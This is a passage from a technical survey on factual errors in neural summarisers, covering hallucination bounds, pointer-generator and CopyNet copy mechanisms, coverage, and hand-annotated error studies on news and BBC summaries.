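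Another argument about scarce data concerns how often each fact occurs. Kalai and Vempala first made it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the latest version is by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They argue that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data occur exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, and these all occur many times.

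The argument starts from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. In a random sample of statements about people's birthdays, the share about people who come up only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. If a fifth of the statements are about people who come up only once, about a fifth of future statements will be about people missing from the sample. The model has no information about those people's birthdays, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. A calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match real frequencies, will mention such people about as often as real texts do and nearly always give a wrong date.

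An earlier paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, has the exact bound. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, $sr$ the share of them that are one-off facts, $E$ the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and $\delta$ a measure of how badly calibrated the model is. Then, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

$$\text{error rate} \ge sr - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

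With $sr = 0.2$, $N$ = 100 million and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate for birthdays is 18 per cent, close to what the simple rule gives. With a million examples it is only 8 per cent.

If each of the 220,000 training examples in a corpus the size of Frefel's gave a different person's birthday, each fact would appear only once, so $sr$ would be 1. A calibrated model answering from memory would then get at least 76 per cent of the birthdays wrong.

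The proof assumes that each correct answer is random and that nothing in the question helps to determine it. A summariser doesn't have to answer from memory, because its input includes the article. The article on Harnau contains the year the town was founded. Even if no training text mentions Harnau, a model can learn from other towns how to find the year that goes with "founded", because the pattern is regular. The bound therefore doesn't apply to a model that reads 1342 and 1407 and picks the wrong one, or to the German summary that placed a state agency in Gelsenkirchen instead of Hannover.

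If the corpus builder has deleted the table that gives the area of Harnau and the model writes an area anyway, it is relying on memory about a small town that its training data may mention once or never. A badly cleaned corpus therefore makes part of the summarising task depend on recall. A current language model also relies on memory when it adds a population the article doesn't give, and it will be right more often about Berlin than about a village.

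Kalai and colleagues also prove more generally that, for any kind of question, including one with an article attached, a model's rate of wrong answers is at least roughly twice the rate at which it fails to tell right answers from wrong ones. This holds for summaries but is not very informative, because it doesn't explain why the model can't tell them apart. They mention in the 2025 paper that access to search may not help with miscalculations and other intrinsic errors.

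The theory has limits even for recall. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the original bound no longer guarantees any errors once the training corpus is large enough compared with the number of possible statements it leaves out. Models also don't have to be calibrated. Miao and Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), deliberately made models overconfident about facts they had learned well, which reduced hallucination. The bound applies to pretrained models, and later training can teach a model to leave out facts it hasn't learned.

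According to Kalai and colleagues, the usual tests discourage models from admitting ignorance because they give no credit for it. They compared two OpenAI models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and got over three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declined many questions and made far fewer errors. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a correct answer earns one point, no answer earns none and a wrong answer loses three, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 per cent. With that penalty, four leading models of late 2025 all scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

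ROUGE gives a summariser the same incentive to guess. If a model leaves "on 37 square kilometres" out of the Harnau lead, all 16 words of its summary are correct and its ROUGE-1 score is 0.89. If it guesses wrongly and writes "on 52 square kilometres", its score is 0.95.

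## Adding a copy mechanism to a summariser

A copy mechanism lets a summariser copy words from the source, including names and numbers missing from its vocabulary. It grew out of the pointer network, a 2015 design that can output only items from its input. Abstractive summaries also use words that are not in the article, so in 2016 and 2017 several groups combined pointing with ordinary word generation. Most of the German Wikipedia summarisers of 2019 and 2020 used one of these combinations.

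### The pointer-generator step by step

The best-known combination is the pointer-generator of See and colleagues. At each step $t$ it begins like a model without copying: it uses the attention weights $a_i^t$ to average the source representations into $h_t^*$, called the context vector. It then combines the context vector with the decoder's state $s_t$ to get the vocabulary distribution, a probability for every word in the fixed vocabulary:

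$$P_{\text{vocab}} = \text{softmax}\big(V'(V[s_t, h_t^*] + b) + b'\big)$$

The square brackets join the two lists of numbers into one, and training sets $V$, $V'$, $b$ and $b'$. A model without copying would choose its next word from $P_{\text{vocab}}$. The pointer-generator first calculates one more number, the generation probability:

$$p_{\text{gen}} = \sigma(w_h \cdot h_t^* + w_s \cdot s_t + w_x \cdot x_t + b_{\text{ptr}})$$

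Here $x_t$ represents the previous word of the summary, training sets $w_h$, $w_s$, $w_x$ and $b_{\text{ptr}}$, and the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The final probability of a word $w$ is a mixture:

$$P(w) = (1-p_{\text{gen}})\sum_{i\ \text{with}\ w_i = w} a_i^t \;+\; p_{\text{gen}}\,P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$$

The sum is the total attention on all positions $i$ where the source has the word $w$. If $w$ is not in the vocabulary, $P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$ is zero, and if $w$ is not in the source, the sum is zero. The model can therefore write any word in its vocabulary or in the source.

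A copy mechanism adds few parameters because it reuses the attention weights. See and colleagues' baseline had 21.5 million parameters, and their pointer-generator needed only 1,153 more. The pointer-generator also trained faster, in a little over three days instead of four and a half.

Training doesn't require labels for which words are copied and which are generated. The loss is still $-\log P(w_t^*)$, where $w_t^*$ is the next word in the reference summary. Minimising it raises $p_{\text{gen}}$ when the vocabulary distribution gives that word a higher probability than the attention does, and lowers it when the reverse is true. If a population figure is in the article but not in the vocabulary, training lowers $p_{\text{gen}}$ and moves attention towards the figure, as it should. But if a lead gives an area that is in the vocabulary and not in the article, training raises $p_{\text{gen}}$.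 Leads with unsupported figures therefore train a pointer-generator to generate figures when it should copy them.

### Two populations and an invented one

Suppose the article on another invented town reads: "Torsau has 4,312 inhabitants. In 1910 it had 1,950." The decoder has written "Torsau has" and puts 0.7 of its attention on 4,312, 0.2 on 1,950 and 0.1 on other words. Neither population is in the vocabulary, but 5,000 is, and it gets a probability of 0.1, the highest of any vocabulary word. With $p_{\text{gen}}$ at 0.2, the final probability of 4,312 is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and that of 5,000 is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

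| Figure | $p_{\text{gen}}$ = 0.2 | $p_{\text{gen}}$ = 0.9 | $p_{\text{gen}}$ = 0.2, attention swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,312 (current population) | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 1,950 (population in 1910) | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| 5,000 (not in the article) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

When $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.9, the invented figure is more probable than the correct one, even though the attention on the correct one hasn't changed. The two are equally probable when $0.7(1-p_{\text{gen}}) = 0.1\,p_{\text{gen}}$, which gives a $p_{\text{gen}}$ of 0.875. If many towns in the training data had about 5,000 inhabitants and the vocabulary distribution gave that figure a probability of 0.5, the two would be equally probable at a much lower $p_{\text{gen}}$, 0.58.

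The last column swaps the two attention weights. The model now writes that Torsau has 1,950 inhabitants, which is the article's figure for an earlier year. More copying would make this error more likely, and at a $p_{\text{gen}}$ of 0, the old population would have a probability of 0.7.

The sum in the formula can also favour a wrong figure, because it adds up the attention on all words with the same spelling. Suppose an article mentions a town's founding in 1342 once and the year 1407 three times, for its market rights, a fire and a new church. If the attention is 0.4 on 1342 and 0.2 on each mention of 1407, then 1407 gets a higher total, 0.6, even though the position with the most attention holds the correct year. The sum helps when the article repeats the correct figure. See and colleagues included it because their model often attended to several occurrences of a word while copying it.

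### What copying can and cannot correct

Copying is most useful for words the model would otherwise rarely or never write. See and colleagues found that their baseline often replaced an uncommon word with a more common one, even when the uncommon word was in the vocabulary. In a story about a British plan to double free childcare for 600,000 children, the baseline wrote "25 children". It also called a New Zealand rugby player Dutch. The pointer-generator got the player's nationality right. It avoided the childcare error by leaving out the number of children, so that example doesn't show that it could have copied the figure.

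A model with a copy mechanism may not use it. Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, found that a pointer-generator tended to copy names and numbers after training on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, but copied very little after training on XSum, a collection of one-sentence BBC summaries.

A model can also copy every word correctly and still get a fact wrong. In the story about Muhammadu Buhari that See and colleagues use, the Nigerian president-elect promises to fight corruption throughout the country and to curb violence in the northeast. The pointer-generator wrote that he would "fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". See and colleagues describe this summary as accurate but repetitive, yet it attaches the location of the second promise to the first, much as the German summariser moved a state agency to Gelsenkirchen.

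If the article doesn't contain the fact, the attention weights still add up to 1, so the copy mechanism has to assign probability to other words in the article. A decoder that has written "Torsau covers" may copy 4,312 simply because it is a number. Truncation has the same effect. The model of Venzin and colleagues, for example, could not copy anything beyond its 400-token limit.

Missing facts also explain why a model with a copy mechanism may still write the placeholder for unknown words. If a training summary contains a figure that is in neither the vocabulary nor the article, the formula gives it a probability of zero and the loss would be infinite. The usual solution is to replace the figure with the placeholder, which the model then learns to write in such sentences. In the German summaries of Fecht and colleagues, unknown words made up 3.6 to 12.7 per cent of the text, depending on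 the version, although all versions could copy.

Venzin and colleagues had the same problem and set the placeholder's probability to zero when generating summaries, so the model had to use its second choice. This makes the text more readable, but it can turn a visible gap into a wrong figure. If the placeholder had a probability of 0.3 and the second choice, 5,000, had 0.09, the reader would see 5,000 and have no reason to doubt it. For an audit, it would be better to keep the placeholder, or at least record where the program removed one.

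### Coverage

Early summarisers often repeated themselves, and copying did not stop this. One of See and colleagues' pointer-generator summaries consists of the same sentence about a footballer three times. Their remedy, coverage, keeps a running total of the attention that each source word has received:

$$c_i^t = \sum_{t'=0}^{t-1} a_i^{t'}$$

The model uses this total as an extra input when it calculates the next attention weights. The score for source word $i$ becomes

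$$e_i^t = v \cdot \tanh(A h_i + B s_t + w_c c_i^t + c),$$

where $w_c$ is a new set of trainable numbers and the plain $c$ is a constant, as in the original attention formula. Training also penalises attention to words that have already had some. For each source word, the penalty counts the smaller of the current attention and the running total:

$$\text{penalty}_t = \sum_i \min(a_i^t, c_i^t)$$

See and colleagues gave this penalty the same weight as the usual loss for the next word. They added coverage only at the end of training, for 3,000 further steps, which took about two hours. Including it from the start interfered with the rest of the training. The running total made no noticeable difference without the penalty.

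In the Torsau example, suppose the model has written one word with attention of 0.7 on 4,312, 0.2 on 1,950 and 0.1 on another word. If it uses the same weights for a second word, the penalty is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1. If it swaps the weights of the two populations, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. Coverage therefore favours the population that the summary has not used yet, whether or not it is the right one. This could cause errors when a summary needs the same source word twice, for example if a town was founded and received its market rights in the same year. The main loss counteracts this when the reference summary repeats the word, but such cases may be too rare in training to matter much.

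In the Buhari summary, coverage happened to remove the error about the northeast along with the repetition. But when Wilber and colleagues added coverage on XSum, the summaries contained more severe hallucinations, although it fixed some summaries that repeated the same words endlessly. XSum summaries are one sentence long, which leaves little room for repetition, so coverage helps less.

Later systems often discouraged repetition during the search for the best summary instead. In *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization*, Gehrmann, Deng and Rush (2018) lowered a candidate's score if any source word received more than 1.0 total attention, and got about the same ROUGE scores as with full coverage. They also rejected any candidate that repeated a three-word sequence. Venzin and colleagues used coverage, which roughly halved repeated noun phrases in early tests, and added a small bonus for candidates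 with a high share of distinct words. None of these methods checks whether the figures in a summary match the article.

### CopyNet and the switch

Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, had introduced a different design, CopyNet, a year before the pointer-generator. It has no $p_{\text{gen}}$. Instead, every vocabulary word $w$ gets a score $\psi_g(w)$ for generating it, every source word $x_j$ gets a score $\psi_c(x_j)$ for copying it, and all the scores compete in one softmax:

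$$P(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(e^{\psi_g(w)} + \sum_{j:\,x_j = w} e^{\psi_c(x_j)}\Big)$$

$Z$ is the sum of all the exponentials, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a word outside the vocabulary, the first term drops out. CopyNet also calculates its copy scores separately, while the pointer-generator reuses the attention weights. See and colleagues preferred an explicit $p_{\text{gen}}$ because it can raise or lower the probability of all copied words at once. This is convenient, but it also means that a high $p_{\text{gen}}$ can outweigh strong attention on the correct population figure. In CopyNet, 5,000 can get a higher probability than 4,312 only if its own score is high enough.

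CopyNet also has what Gu and colleagues call a selective read, which should help with dates. After copying a word, the decoder receives the encoder's representation of that word at its position in the source, which makes the model more likely to copy the next word. A model that has copied "10 September" from a sentence about a politician's death is then well placed to continue with the right year. If the copied word occurs several times, the model has to weight the possible positions. The article on Samuel Sullivan Cox in Venzin and colleagues' appendix mentions 4 March in five different years, so a model that gives the most weight to the wrong position could easily finish the date with the wrong year.

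Gu and colleagues tested CopyNet's ability to copy exactly on strings of random symbols, where knowledge of language doesn't help. The model had to learn rules such as "repeat the variable part of the input and change the rest in a fixed way", and an answer counted only if every symbol was right. With one variable part to repeat, CopyNet was right 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 69.4 per cent for a model with attention but no copying. When the input had two variable parts and the rule required repeating only one, CopyNet's accuracy fell to 68.2 per cent and the other model's to 40.7 per cent. The task is artificial, but it resembles the choice between two populations, and the results suggest that selecting the right string is harder than reproducing it.

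Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, used a switch to choose between generating and pointing. At each step their model calculates the probability of generating, with a formula much like the one for $p_{\text{gen}}$, and then either generates a word from the vocabulary or points to a position in the source, without mixing the two distributions. *Pointing the Unknown Words* (2016) describes parallel work with the same kind of switch.

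The difference matters when copying and generating have similar probabilities. If the probability of generating is 0.6 in the Torsau example, a pointer-generator gives 4,312 a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and 5,000 a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so it writes the right figure. A model that follows the switch alone will generate, because 0.6 is more than half, and will write 5,000, the most probable word in its vocabulary.

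Nallapati and colleagues also trained the pointer only on summary words that were missing from the vocabulary. A common year such as 1950 would probably be in the vocabulary, so the model would learn to generate it even when the year appears in the article. For a missing word that occurred several times in the source, they trained the pointer on the first occurrence. This is reasonable for a person's name, which refers to the same person throughout, but riskier for figures. If a biography first mentions 1857 as the year of a wedding and later as the year of an election, a summary sentence about the election would train the pointer on the wedding year. See and colleagues avoided both problems by letting their model learn when to copy and by adding up the probability of copying each occurrence of a word.

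### Copying in a Transformer

The Transformer, which replaced older networks in most summarisers from about 2018, calculates many sets of attention weights in parallel, each in a component called an attention head. A designer has to decide which head's weights to use for copying. Gehrmann and colleagues picked one head at random and used its weights as the copy distribution. Their CopyTransformer scored about the same on ROUGE as a pointer-generator, so the choice of head apparently didn't matter much, presumably because training adapts whichever head is chosen.

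*Multi-stage Pretraining for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) also takes the copy distribution from a single head, but it mixes the raw scores for copying and generation before applying the softmax, whereas a pointer-generator mixes two probability distributions. This simplifies the loss, but the model no longer has separate probabilities for copying and generating a word, which makes it harder to trace where a figure came from when diagnosing an error.

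Parida and Motlicek (2019), in *Abstract Text Summarization*, describe the copying in their German Transformer as a fallback for unknown words. If the model copies only unknown words, copying can't correct a wrong word that is in the vocabulary. This might be why their best-scoring model still put a restaurant ship in Kotka instead of Helsinki, since a Finnish city may well be in the vocabulary. But they don't report which words the model copied, so it could instead have copied "Kotka" from elsewhere in the article.

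Gehrmann and colleagues restricted what their models could copy. A separate network, the content selector, estimates how likely each source word is to appear in the summary. When the summariser runs, it sets the copy probability to zero for every word whose estimate is below a threshold and rescales the rest. In the Torsau example, this would prevent the summariser from copying the old population if the selector ruled out 1,950. If the selector ruled out 4,312 instead, the summariser could only generate a figure or copy the old one. The selector could rule out correct figures fairly often, because it found only a little over 60 per cent of the words it should have selected. It also learns from reference summaries which words are important, and an old population may be important enough to pass.

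Most Transformers can already write any figure from fragments, so the original reason for adding a pointer mostly disappears. The remaining reason is that a pointer favours material from the source. Copying one fragment at a time can still mix two figures, for example by joining the start of 4,312 to the end of 1,950 to make 4,950. CopyNet's selective read was an early way to keep copied pieces together. *BLooP* (2026) describes a recent method, LargePiG, that uses a large language model's own attention weights for copying.

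### A second encoder for facts

Venzin and colleagues saw that their pointer-generator still made up facts, so they added a component from *Faithful to the Original* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2017), a paper on news headlines. One source sentence in that paper reported that the return of Bosnian refugees had been postponed because the UN refugee agency had pulled out of a joint scheme. A standard model took its words from the source but combined them wrongly, writing that the Bosnians were postponed and that the agency had pulled out of Bosnia.

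To prevent this, Cao and colleagues used software to extract short statements of who did what from each sentence, such as "repatriation was postponed friday". A second encoder reads these statements while the first reads the sentence. Each encoder has its own attention and context vector, and a gate decides how much of each to use. In Venzin and colleagues' version, the gate is

$$g_t = \sigma\big(W_f[h_t^{\text{article}}, h_t^{\text{fact}}] + b_f\big)$$

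and the combined context vector is

$$h_t^* = g_t \odot h_t^{\text{article}} + (1-g_t) \odot h_t^{\text{fact}}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the model learns $W_f$ and $b_f$ during training. If an entry of $g_t$ is close to 1, the corresponding entry of the result comes mostly from the article, and if it is close to 0, mostly from the extracted facts.

Cao and colleagues checked 100 headlines by hand. The standard model had 27 with false content and the model with the fact encoder had 6, a difference much too large to be due to chance. However, their data had a "#" in place of every digit, so the test didn't measure whether the method helps with dates or populations. Neither model could copy words, so the test also doesn't show what a fact encoder adds to a pointer-generator.

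It would probably help less in the German system. The extraction software that Cao and colleagues used did not support German, so Venzin and colleagues wrote a simpler procedure that looks for a subject, a verb and an object, with no place for a date. Their example is a sentence about coalitions that formed in five cities after the local elections of 2009 and 2014. The extracted facts contain two of the cities and neither year. A population figure could be kept as part of an object, as in "Torsau has 4,312 inhabitants". But the procedure also discards any statement without a named entity, so it would probably discard "The town has 4,312 inhabitants", unless the software counts the number as a named entity.

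The extracted facts also don't seem to directly affect which of two populations the model chooses. In the formulas, the combined context vector affects the vocabulary distribution and $p_{\text{gen}}$, so the facts can make the model more inclined to copy, but the copy probabilities still come from the attention on the article.

Venzin and colleagues do not report testing the fact encoder's effect separately. They print three summaries from the complete system, including the one with the agency in Gelsenkirchen, but none from a version without the encoder.

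## Whether copying reduced factual errors in tests

Between 2019 and 2021, several groups had people mark errors in summaries written by models that could copy. In tests on English news, the pointer-generator made far fewer false statements than a similar model without copying when the summaries stayed close to the article's wording, but it did little better than other models when they departed from it. For German Wikipedia, the closest comparison of a model with and without copying measured only word overlap.

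### Errors marked by hand on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles

*What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020) gives the most detailed count. Three language professionals marked errors in summaries of 150 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, without knowing which of ten systems had produced each summary. They used a scheme called PolyTope, which has eight types of error. Two of these, intrinsic and extrinsic inaccuracies, concern false content. Unsupported material counts as an extrinsic inaccuracy only if it is also untrue. An "addition" is accurate but irrelevant material from the article. The table gives the counts for the six abstractive systems.

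| System | Copy mechanism | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Additions | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder with attention | No | 304 | 42 | 125 | 31.9 |
| Pointer-generator | Yes | 14 | 0 | 117 | 38.9 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | Yes | 16 | 0 | 143 | 39.9 |
| Bottom-Up | Yes, for selected words | 68 | 4 | 207 | 41.2 |
| BertSumExtAbs | No | 7 | 0 | 165 | 41.9 |
| BART | No | 2 | 0 | 135 | 43.3 |

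See and colleagues' baseline produced 346 inaccuracies, or 2.3 per summary, while their pointer-generator produced 14, or about one for every eleven summaries. That gap is too large to be due to chance. The human-written reference summaries had 63 inaccuracies under the same scheme, mainly from unsupported content, such as "on Wednesday" where the article had "April 1".

The annotators labeled most errors by the model without a copy mechanism as intrinsic, probably because they counted an invented figure as intrinsic if it contradicted one in the article. If they had sorted the errors by where the wrong material came from, many of the 304 would probably have been extrinsic, the kind that copying should prevent. The table is therefore weak evidence that copying helps a model choose between two figures in the same article.

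The annotators also labelled the part of the sentence that each error affected, with one label for numbers and times and another for places and names. These labels would be useful for auditing dates and populations, but the paper reports the breakdown for only one system, an extractive one with no inaccuracies of either kind. The researchers released the labelled summaries, so anyone could count these errors for the other systems.

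### How far a weak baseline flatters copying

The baseline made 160 errors of all types per 1,000 words, compared with 70 for the pointer-generator, and repeated itself twice as often. Its fixed vocabulary also lacked many names and numbers. The comparison therefore measures how well copying compensates for missing vocabulary, a problem that later models don't have.

BertSumExtAbs and BART had no copy mechanism but made only 7 and 2 intrinsic errors, compared with the pointer-generator's 14. The difference could easily be chance for BertSumExtAbs but probably isn't for BART, unless several of the pointer-generator's errors came from the same few summaries. Both models use pretraining, and both build words from fragments, so they can write any name or number. The test can't separate the effects of these two features, but it shows that a model could reproduce details accurately without a pointer.

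One of BertSumExtAbs's remaining errors is a wrong percentage. The article describes a British survey in which 12 per cent of the men who washed their own cars did so regularly, and 5 per cent of respondents had ever asked their children to do it. The summary gives 12 per cent as the share who had asked their children. A copy mechanism might not have prevented this error, since it could have copied either percentage from the article.

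### Two systems that copied and made more errors

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) compared three systems on 100 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Nine crowdworkers read each summary beside its article and judged whether each sentence was correct. A summary counted as incorrect if the combined judgement on any of its sentences was "incorrect".

| System | Incorrect summaries | ROUGE-1 |
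|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 8% | 39.5 |
| Sentence selection and rewriting | 26% | 40.9 |
| Bottom-Up | 25% | 41.5 |

The figure of 8 per cent fits well with the PolyTope count of 16 inaccuracies in 150 summaries from the same model, so at most 11 per cent of those summaries contained any.

The test doesn't measure the effect of adding a copy mechanism, because none of the three systems is a plain model without one. It does show that having one doesn't guarantee few errors. Bottom-Up, by Gehrmann and colleagues, can also copy, but only words that a separate network has selected, and it had three times as many incorrect summaries as the pointer-generator. Falke and colleagues suggest that the two worse systems made more errors because they reworded more. The PolyTope researchers instead attribute Bottom-Up's errors to its restriction on copying, which can leave the model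 without information it needs. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them separately.

One of Bottom-Up's errors illustrates the second explanation. An article reports that a man died after a neighbour punched him, and that the neighbour got bail. The summary names the dead man as the one who got bail. If the selecting network had ruled out the neighbour's name at that point, the model would have had trouble writing it, but the paper doesn't report which words the network selected.

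The pointer-generator made similar errors, but less often. One article was about a man who had used a blog to defend offensive views. The summary attributed the blog to Natalie Bennett, then leader of the Green Party of England and Wales. Falke and colleagues also list confused numbers among the common mistakes of the three systems, but don't say how many of these errors they found.

### A much smaller advantage on BBC summaries

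*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) included a pointer-generator in its study of XSum, a collection of one-sentence BBC summaries. Three annotators marked the unsupported words in 500 summaries from each source. The table gives the share of summaries with at least one word that all three marked.

| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
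| Pointer-generator | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer pretrained as BERT | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The pointer-generator had the lowest rate of extrinsic errors and the highest rate of intrinsic errors. This pattern would fit the idea that copying replaces some invented words with misused ones, but the evidence is thin. The differences in intrinsic errors among the four models were not statistically significant. The pointer-generator made significantly fewer extrinsic errors than the convolutional network, but it did not differ significantly from either Transformer. The models also differ in architecture, so copying isn't the only possible cause.

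The pointer-generator looks worse when unsupported text is counted in words, because its unsupported passages were longer, averaging 8.5 words against 6.1 for the pretrained Transformer. Maynez and colleagues added up the marks of all three annotators, multiplied the number of extrinsic passages by their average length, and got 12,075 words for the pointer-generator and 9,302 for the pretrained Transformer. The same calculation gives about 11,500 words for the Transformer without pretraining, so by this measure the model with a copy mechanism invented more text than either Transformer.

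The pointer-generator's best result was an extrinsic rate 5 points below the plain Transformer's. That is a far smaller improvement than the drop from 346 inaccuracies to 14 on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. The counting rules differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

### How often the model chose to copy

The weight the model gives to generating a word instead of copying it, $p_{\text{gen}}$, explains much of the contrast. In a 2021 study, Wilber and colleagues recorded it for every word in the summaries of two pointer-generators. It averaged 0.204 in See and colleagues' own model, which was trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, and 0.828 in a model that used the same code but was trained on XSum.

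Full stops made up 5 per cent of the tokens and had an average $p_{\text{gen}}$ of 0.915, so the first average slightly understates how much the model copied. Without full stops, the average is about 0.17.

Wilber and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts $p_{\text{gen}}$ from the type of word, its place in the sentence and the summarizer's uncertainty. On CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, currency signs, names and numbers all had markedly lower values than other words. On XSum, the summarizer still tended to copy names and foreign words, but Wilber and colleagues do not single out numbers as copied.

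In the Torsau example, when $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.204, the correct population, 4,312, is much more probable than the invented 5,000. When $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.828, the correct figure is only slightly more probable (0.12 against 0.08), and 5,000 would be more probable if the vocabulary distribution favoured it more strongly.

The XSum model learned to rely on its vocabulary rather than on copying because many of its training summaries contain words that the article lacks. It mostly copied when its vocabulary distribution was uncertain and its attention was concentrated on a few words. Copying therefore doesn't prevent errors when the vocabulary distribution gives a wrong word high probability. If a stock phrase makes "Austrian" almost certain, the model is unlikely to copy a different nationality from the article.

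ROUGE scores fit the same explanation. Wilber and colleagues report that the pointer-generator raised ROUGE-1 by nine points on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and by one point on XSum. Coverage accounts for part of the nine-point gain, since the published scores are 31.3 for the baseline, 36.4 with copying, and 39.5 with both copying and coverage.

Even when the XSum model copied a name correctly, it could invent the rest of the sentence. In a summary about a crash on the Smiler rollercoaster, it copied the ride's name but wrote that firefighters were still searching for a man, when the article described the rescue as over. Another article was about the actress Tippi Hedren, "now 86", who was alive and had written a memoir. A version of the model with coverage gave the correct age but wrote that an actress had died at 86.

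### Forcing a model to generate or to copy

Wilber and colleagues also changed $p_{\text{gen}}$ directly. They took the model trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and set a minimum, $p_{\min}$, while it wrote:

$$p_{\text{gen}}^* = p_{\min} + (1-p_{\min})\,p_{\text{gen}}$$

The model behaves normally when $p_{\min}$ is 0 and can't copy when it is 1. At 0.75, a word whose $p_{\text{gen}}$ would normally be 0.2 has a value of 0.8 instead, so copying gets a fifth of the total weight.

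One of their test articles was about the footballer Raheem Sterling, then 20 years old, who had scored six goals that season.

| $p_{\min}$ | Age in the summary | Goals in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25 and 0.5 | Not given | Six |
| 0.75 | 20 | Six in one sentence, three in the next |
| 1 | 19 | Four in one sentence, three in the next |

At 1, the summary also opened with a match between Manchester United and Manchester City that the article didn't mention. In another case, the article was about an 18-year-old model, but the summary without copying was about a 33-year-old with a new album.

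These examples make it very likely that the model got its figures from the pointer, but they don't show how well a model trained without one would do. Because this model could copy numbers during training, there was little pressure on its vocabulary distribution to learn them. Switching off copying afterwards is therefore a harsher test than training without it. Wilber and colleagues also print only a few articles, so there is no error rate to compare.

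A developer worried about invented figures might force the model to copy, most simply by putting an upper limit on $p_{\text{gen}}$. The XSum results give a rough idea of how much this could help. Of the pointer-generator's summaries, 63.3 per cent had an extrinsic error, 19.9 per cent had an intrinsic one and 75.3 per cent had at least one of either kind. If forced copying removed every extrinsic error and changed nothing else, the share of summaries with an error would fall from 75.3 to 19.9 per cent.

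Forced copying turns extrinsic errors into intrinsic ones, because a model that has started a sentence about a missing fact, such as an area, has to finish it with something else from the article. Intrinsic errors are harder to spot because a search for the wrong number will find it in the article. Forced copying would work better if the model could also learn to leave the missing fact out.

Another method is to train the switch between copying and generating directly. The developer labels each word of the reference summary "copy" if it occurs in the article and "generate" if it doesn't, and penalises the model for choosing wrongly. This should help with a founding date that the article states clearly, but the method still depends on clean training pairs. A figure that is only in the lead gets the label "generate", so the model learns to invent figures, as it does with the usual loss. If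 the lead gives an area of 37 square kilometres and the article mentions only a bus line 37, the label is "copy", and the model learns to take the area from the bus line.

### Long copied passages and wrongly joined clauses

According to *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, copy mechanisms introduce irrelevant material because the model tends to copy long sequences whole. The paper's counts don't support this for the plain pointer-generator, which made 117 such additions, compared with 125 for the baseline. With coverage, the count rose to 143. In one example, the article described a football fan who set his girlfriend a written test about his favourite club, and the pointer-generator with coverage ended its summary with the article's joke about calculators being allowed.

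Long copied passages are mostly a nuisance in an encyclopedia summary because they take up space and can include figures the reader doesn't need, such as the population of a neighbouring village. The more serious errors occur when a model copies part of a sentence and skips the rest. Wilber and colleagues found that the pointer-generator most often reworded its source by cutting sentences short. It usually cut them at a grammatical boundary, so the result reads well.

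Omitting part of the source sometimes changed its meaning. According to one article, people had encouraged Queen Elizabeth II to wear a riding helmet, but she was reluctant because of her hair. The pointer-generator with coverage left out her reluctance, producing the sentence she "has been encouraged to wear one because of her hair". Another article reported that Prince George might soon be an older brother because the duchess was due to give birth in April, but the same kind of model produced a summary in which Prince George was due to give birth.

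Falke and colleagues give an example in which a summary clearly joins two phrases from its source. The source sentence says, in essence, that a house built for a former Australian prime minister has been opened for inspection. The system that selects and rewrites sentences produced "the home was built for inspection". Both source phrases contain the word "for", and the summary starts with the first phrase and ends with the second.

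A pointer-generator could easily make this error. After it has written "for", its output doesn't show which "for" it copied. The decoder's state may contain that information, but the model has to learn to keep it. Dates are especially vulnerable because the same short words come before most of them. In the article on Harnau, "in" comes before both 1342 and 1407. A model that copies the "in" before 1342 and then continues from the one before 1407 will wrongly write "Merchants from the coast founded Harnau in 1407", using only words from the article.

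Gehrmann and colleagues' system gave a woman's birth date as the date of her death. It summarised an article about the death of a 117-year-old woman, born on March 5, 1898, and wrote that the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898".

Coverage may make such joins more likely. The PolyTope researchers looked only at articles for which the plain pointer-generator had not repeated itself, so coverage had no repetition to fix. Adding coverage lowered the average quality score on these articles from 77.5 to 74.1 out of 100. The researchers suggest that coverage pushes the model's attention forward through the article and so interferes with how it chooses content. But the total number of intrinsic errors rose only from 14 to 16, which could be chance.

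### Copying on German Wikipedia

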